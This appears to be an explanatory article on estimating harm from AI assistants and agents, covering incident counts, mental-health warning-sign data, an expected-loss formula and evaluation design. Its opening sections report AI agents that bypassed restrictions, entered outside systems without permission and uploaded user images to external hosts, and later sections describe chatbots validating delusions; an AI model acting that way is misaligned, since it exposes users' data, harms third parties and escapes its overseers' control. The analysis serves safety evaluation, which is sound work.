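On 28 September 2026, an OpenAI safety executive said the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope and authorization", according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, played down the decision and described the model as "a little bit worse" on a few evaluations. Neither statement includes a failure rate, so it is unclear how far the model fell short. OpenAI launched Dots, its personal agent, on 29 September using the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

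OpenAI has also acknowledged 53 cases in which its agents uploaded user-provided images to outside hosting sites. TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil* reports that this happened during research and evaluation and that the images were at unlisted links. Such links don't normally appear in searches, but anyone who obtains one can open the image. The article doesn't say whether any outsider did. It also doesn't give the total number of tasks, so a rate can't be calculated from it.

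Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* describes cases at OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic in which models entered outside computer systems without permission during tests. Google, Meta and Anthropic attributed theirs to misconfigured test environments, while OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them.

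These cases apply only partly to consumer products. Several of the tests asked models to look for security weaknesses, which few people ask of a personal assistant, and no user was there to approve each action. The tendency to look for a workaround when blocked probably applies to consumer products too, as the gym booking in Melbourne suggests. With approvals switched on, a consumer agent should stop before a payment or a sensitive message, but it may not stop before uploading a file if the software doesn't class the upload as sensitive. An ordinary user is also less likely than a testing team to read the logs, so similar behaviour could go unnoticed for longer.

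### Counting incidents over time

Axios reporter Madison Mills told CBS News that tens of thousands of security incidents could be under investigation at Anthropic and OpenAI. The incidents vary widely in seriousness, and there is no earlier figure to compare this one with.

The rise in incidents without an attacker in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* provides a rough trend. It amounts to an increase from about 1.1 a month in 2025 to 7.7 a month in the first ten months of 2026. To estimate how the risk changed, this sevenfold increase has to be corrected for growth in use and in reporting:

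change in risk per use = change in count / (change in use × change in reporting)

Evidence on how much agents are used is patchy and mostly about coding. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. If agent use quadrupled between the two periods and incidents became twice as likely to be reported, the number of reported incidents would have risen eightfold with no change in risk. A sevenfold increase would mean that each use had become slightly safer. If use only doubled and reporting stayed the same, the risk per use would have risen about three and a half times. Both scenarios are plausible, so the catalogue can't show whether agents became safer or more dangerous. It also contains little about Muse or dots, which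 launched only in September.

The result also depends on whether incidents are counted per user or per hour of work. In Claude Code, the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. An agent that works twice as long has roughly twice as many chances to go wrong, so incidents per user can rise even while incidents per hour fall. The hourly rate is the right measure for comparing two models, but the risk to a user who now leaves her agent running all night depends on the total number of incidents.

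## Estimating the effect of an upgrade

People use a better assistant more, so an upgrade that makes each action safer can still increase the total harm. Any estimate has to start from the rate of harm before the upgrade. For psychological harm, the best figures come from OpenAI's data on ChatGPT and from psychiatric records, which measure very different things.

### Warning signs among ChatGPT users

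OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of a crisis in a given week. The company defined the signs, had clinicians review the definitions, and used a detection system to flag conversations that might fit them.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
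| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The first two head counts are from the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. They imply 800 million weekly users, which is also the assumed total for the third. Some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added. The message share for suicide is also defined more broadly than the user share, because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

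OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these numbers a lot. In an invented example, 500 of a million users are in crisis. A detector finds 400 of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, or about 300 people. The reported rate is 0.07%, although three in seven of the flagged users are not in crisis. If the next version wrongly flags 0.06%, the reported rate rises to 0.1% with no change in the users.

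The weekly share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania, 0.07%, isn't enough to calculate the yearly share either. The yearly share is also 0.07% if the same people show signs every week, but about 3.6% if different people do each week.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published newer weekly shares. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026. If the old shares still applied, 840,000 of them would show signs of possible psychosis or mania, and 1.8 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning. Nobody outside the company can check whether those shares still hold.

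These are counts of warning signs. Someone may have planned suicide before opening ChatGPT, and a good reply may help them. The counts roughly indicate how many people in crisis could receive a bad reply, but not how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

### Harm in psychiatric records

Olsen and colleagues studied 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. Reiter says the notes came from 1.5 million people, but that is close to the region's whole population of about 1.4 million.

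Researchers searched 10.7 million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. The main problem was delusions for 11 of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and eating disorders for five. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company or to learn about their illness.

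The 38 patients make up 0.07% of the total, which coincidentally matches OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania. OpenAI's figure is the share of all users who showed one kind of sign in one week, while the Danish figure is the share of psychiatric patients with any kind of possible harm in their notes over almost three years.

The Danish count includes only patients in psychiatric care whose clinicians noted their chatbot use in words that the search would find. Clinicians didn't routinely ask about chatbots, and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only Gemini. The true number is therefore probably higher than 38, though it could be lower, since a chatbot may not have caused the harm in every case. The number of such notes rose over time. In NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*, Østergaard, one of the researchers, attributes part of the rise to greater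 awareness among staff.

An American study also compares percentages that measure different things. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In notes from December 2022 to April 2026, they found 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use had apparently worsened a psychosis. They write that this converges with OpenAI's figures, which include 0.01% of messages, but a share of patients over 40 months can't confirm a share of messages.

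The two medical studies are easier to compare with each other. The 11 Danish patients with delusions make up 0.02% of the total, fairly close to the 0.013% in the American study. Both figures could still be much too low, because they depend on what clinicians wrote down.

### The expected-loss formula

For harms with a price, such as wrong purchases, a developer can estimate the total directly:

expected loss = users × occasions per user × chance of harm per occasion × loss per event × share not recovered

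In this invented example, an upgrade halves a shopping agent's error rate, and users respond by letting it buy eight times as much.

| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Purchases per user per month | 10 | 80 |
| Share of purchases that are wrong | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Wrong purchases per month | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Loss per wrong purchase | $40 | $40 |
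| Share not recovered | 30% | 30% |
| Expected loss per month | $600,000 | $2.4 million |

The expected loss per purchase falls from 6 cents to 3 cents, but the expected loss per user rises from $0.60 to $2.40 a month. A developer who reports only the error rate would call this upgrade an improvement, while a consumer group that counts wrong purchases would say it made things worse, and both would be using accurate numbers.

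Let n be the number of occasions per user and p the chance of harm on each one, with 0 for before the upgrade and 1 for after. If the other terms stay the same, the total loss rises when:

n₁ × p₁ > n₀ × p₀, or equivalently n₁ / n₀ > p₀ / p₁

So harm rises when use grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. In the example, the loss would have stayed at $600,000 if users had gone from 10 purchases to 20. With 80 purchases, the loss would rise unless the error rate fell to 0.0625%, or one purchase in 1,600.

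The other terms can change too. If unattended shopping means that more users discover mistakes after the return period ends, the share of losses not recovered might rise from 30% to 60%. This would cancel the benefit of halving the error rate, even if users bought nothing more. An agent that starts booking flights as well as ordering groceries raises the loss per event. Overall, harm rises when the product of the five ratios of new to old values exceeds one.

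### Choosing the numbers

The "before" column should describe what would have happened without the upgrade, which may differ from last month's figures. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. Suppose users would have reached 40 purchases a month with the old model. At the old error rate, they would have had 200,000 wrong purchases, the same number as with the upgrade, so the upgrade would have caused none of the increase.

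The loss per event must be the average for purchases that go wrong, not for all purchases, because expensive purchases may go wrong more often. Suppose a mistake would cost $10 on nine purchases in ten and $310 on the tenth. The average over all purchases is $40, but if the expensive ones go wrong three times as often as the cheap ones, the average mistake costs $85. The original loss estimate of $600,000 would then rise to about $1.3 million.

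Errors in the inputs also multiply. If three of the five terms are each twice their assumed values, the loss is eight times the estimate. A range reflects this uncertainty better than a single figure, and the term with the widest range is the one to measure next.

Users may still be better off overall when the total is higher. In the example, the 70 extra purchases add $1.80 to a user's expected monthly loss, or about 2.6 cents each, which many people would pay to avoid an errand. But the losses are uneven, since most users have no wrong purchase in a given month, while someone on a tight budget may lose $40 she needed for food.

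### Why the formula fails for delusion and suicide

The formula uses averages, but the risk of delusion or suicide is concentrated in a small number of people. Suppose a million users each talk to an assistant for an hour a week, 1,000 of them are prone to delusions, and an upgrade raises total use by 1%. The formula would give the same answer whether every user talks for an extra 36 seconds a week or all the extra time comes from the vulnerable users, who would then go from one hour a week to eleven.

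Averages can hide extremely heavy use. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, but just under 2% use it for more than three hours straight, according to OpenAI figures in The Indian Express's *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. A developer also can't find everyone at risk by asking about past psychosis, because 17 of the 28 patients in the study by Bergson and colleagues were in their first psychotic episode. In 18 cases, the chatbot seemed to worsen existing symptoms, and in only three it seemed to set off new ones in someone previously healthy.

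The loss from a death also has no sensible price. If a developer put a money value on preventing a death, as governments do when they decide which roads to make safer, a suicide would equal some number of wrong purchases, and a fall in wrong purchases could hide an additional death. The share of the loss that is not recovered is also meaningless for a death.

The last problem is that the chance of harm from a message depends on how many messages came before it. Safeguards weaken in long conversations, and a user who has read 300 agreeable replies may be far more certain of her beliefs than she was after three. An upgrade that makes people talk longer can therefore also raise the chance of harm per message, so the old rate no longer applies. If harmful events were only clustered, the estimate would still hold, because their expected number would be the same.

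For these harms, a developer should count people and follow them over time. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) recommends evaluating whole dialogues instead of final replies. Useful measures include how many turns pass before the assistant first supports a delusion, whether that support grows, and whether the assistant keeps suggesting outside help.

Transcripts can't show a user's state of mind, since two people can write similar words in very different states. Morrin and colleagues therefore also want researchers to ask participants how certain they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence and how strongly they want to continue, and to find out how they sleep afterwards. With patients' consent, researchers could link transcripts to hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm.

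A developer could then report several separate numbers for the old and new models, such as how many users per 100,000 had delusional conversations lasting more than a week, how many of them received replies that supported the delusion, and how many needed hospital care. The developer should also report deaths separately, even if there are too few to show a difference between the models.

### Retesting the same cases before release

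A developer should run the old and new models on the same cases, with memory, tools and approvals set as users will have them. For a shopping agent, the test account should have a saved card, a full mailbox and months of stored notes, some of them outdated. The test should also include store credit, as in the bikini purchase, and users who have switched off some approvals.

An empty test account can behave differently from a real one. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, used new teenage accounts to test ChatGPT's alerts to parents. Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* reports that parents received no alerts during conversations of up to an hour about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating. Alerts arrived only for much older accounts with weeks of such conversations. OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take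 hours, so much of the testing may have ended too early. Common Sense Media says some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. Either way, results from new accounts alone wouldn't show what happens in a family that set up the controls a month ago.

The consumer app can also differ from the version developers use through a programming interface. In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, published a test in which 157 simulated users talked to 77 model variants. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Apart from banners offering crisis resources, the consumer apps weren't generally safer than the programming interface. But companies had already removed the older models from their apps, so Transluce couldn't compare the old and new products as users experienced them. A developer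 can make that comparison if it runs the tests before withdrawing the old model.

The choice of test cases can exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built new tests around cases its existing models didn't yet handle well. Like the selection of conversations in *DelusionEval*, this selection favours any newer model. The test set should therefore also include random cases and cases that the old model got right.

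OpenAI's October 2025 update shows how much the result depends on the method. The table gives the reduction in replies that did not meet the company's standards.

| Topic | Automated test of hard cases | Estimate from real traffic | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

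The first column is calculated from OpenAI's scores. For psychosis and mania, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%, so the share of failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The columns aren't fully comparable, because the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with an earlier GPT-5. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, using the 89% in a forecast would give less than a third as many bad replies as using the 65%.

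A test can also be too small to show which model makes fewer errors. A developer needs about 9,400 purchases with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 0.5% and 0.25% at the usual 5% significance level. Visa's shopping test had 990 runs. With that many purchases per model, the developer would expect about five errors from one model and two or three from the other, and chance could easily reverse the order.

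Test cases from before an upgrade can't be used to find harms from the abilities it adds. If an upgrade lets an agent telephone shops, tests based on last year's purchases won't cover what it promises on the phone. Developers need new cases for each new ability. They should also replace old cases regularly, since a model trained on the test cases can pass them without improving elsewhere.

### Testing long conversations

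Many multi-turn tests stop after five turns, according to Morrin and colleagues, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. OpenAI used a 40-turn test for self-harm in October 2025. Transluce's simulated conversations average about 20 messages, judging by its totals. OpenAI later said that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, as reported in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*.

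Even if 99% of replies are good, a conversation with 200 replies would contain two bad ones on average. Those failures probably cluster, so most conversations may have none while a few have many. The developer should report how many conversations went badly as well as the percentage of good replies.

Long tests can make a model look safer than it is if the simulated users state their problems too plainly. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company Mpathic in which models generally handled explicit suicide risk well, but almost all struggled with subtler signs. In particular, they missed important clues about eating disorders. In Transluce's tests, recent models would still help a user with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that she was writing about her own suicide.

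MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI published in September 2026, contains 1,215 synthetic conversations, 28.3% of which are emergencies. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* points out that this mix doesn't match how often topics occur in ChatGPT. The average score therefore doesn't measure how often replies are good in real use.

A test may also count an abrupt refusal as a success. Morrin and colleagues cite evidence from psychotherapy and crisis lines that sudden endings can interrupt recovery, though they acknowledge that this doesn't prove chatbot refusals do harm. A developer could check whether simulated users still receive an offer of help after a refusal, but only a study of real users can show whether people accept it.

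An agent also needs a long test that includes actions. The developer could simulate six weeks of errands in which the user changes her travel dates, a stored note becomes outdated and a cancellation deadline passes overnight. Simulated shops and airlines will still be more predictable than real ones, whose pages time out and prices change during checkout.

### Watching refunds, reversals and complaints

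After release, refunds are the most direct sign of wrong purchases, but they arrive late. Suppose 1% of purchases end in a refund with either model, half of them within two weeks. A developer who compares the new model's refund rate two weeks after purchase with the old model's final rate will see 0.5% against 1% and may conclude that the upgrade halved the error rate. A fair comparison counts refunds over the same period after purchase for both models.

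Refunds also depend on the shop's rules and on whether the user bothers to ask for one. Someone whose agent buys 80 things a month may not notice an unnecessary $8 cable, or may keep it because returning it takes half an hour. So the refund rate can fall while the number of wrong purchases rises. The refund rate can also rise for harmless reasons, such as the agent buying more clothes, which people often return because they don't fit.

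Reversals are actions that somebody later undoes, such as a cancelled booking, a restored file or a corrected memory. Counting them helps find mistakes that never involved a payment. But an email to the wrong person can't be reversed, so the count leaves out some of the worst harms. An agent that learns to repair its own mistakes will also produce more reversals while doing less damage. Developers should therefore record who reversed each action, how long the reversal took and whether the user lost anything in the meantime.

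Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports from people who said a chatbot had harmed their own mental health or that of someone close to them. Clinically experienced raters found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports (55%), and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. People chose whether to report and nobody verified their accounts, so the study can't show what share of all psychological harm from chatbots involves delusions. The paper describes its findings as preliminary signals, not evidence of prevalence or causation.

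Complaints rise when newspapers cover a case or when the developer makes the report button easier to find. They can also stay low while harm grows, because users who like flattering replies have no reason to complain, and someone who is delusional may see the assistant as the only one who believes her. Outsiders see even less because, as Reiter notes, companies treat user feedback as commercially sensitive.

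To estimate how many harms users don't report, a developer could choose several hundred users at random and, with their permission, go through their agents' recent actions with them. If they found 30 wrong purchases and the users had reported only six of them, the true number would be about five times the number of complaints. The developer would have to repeat this after each major upgrade, because users who trust the new model more may check its work less.
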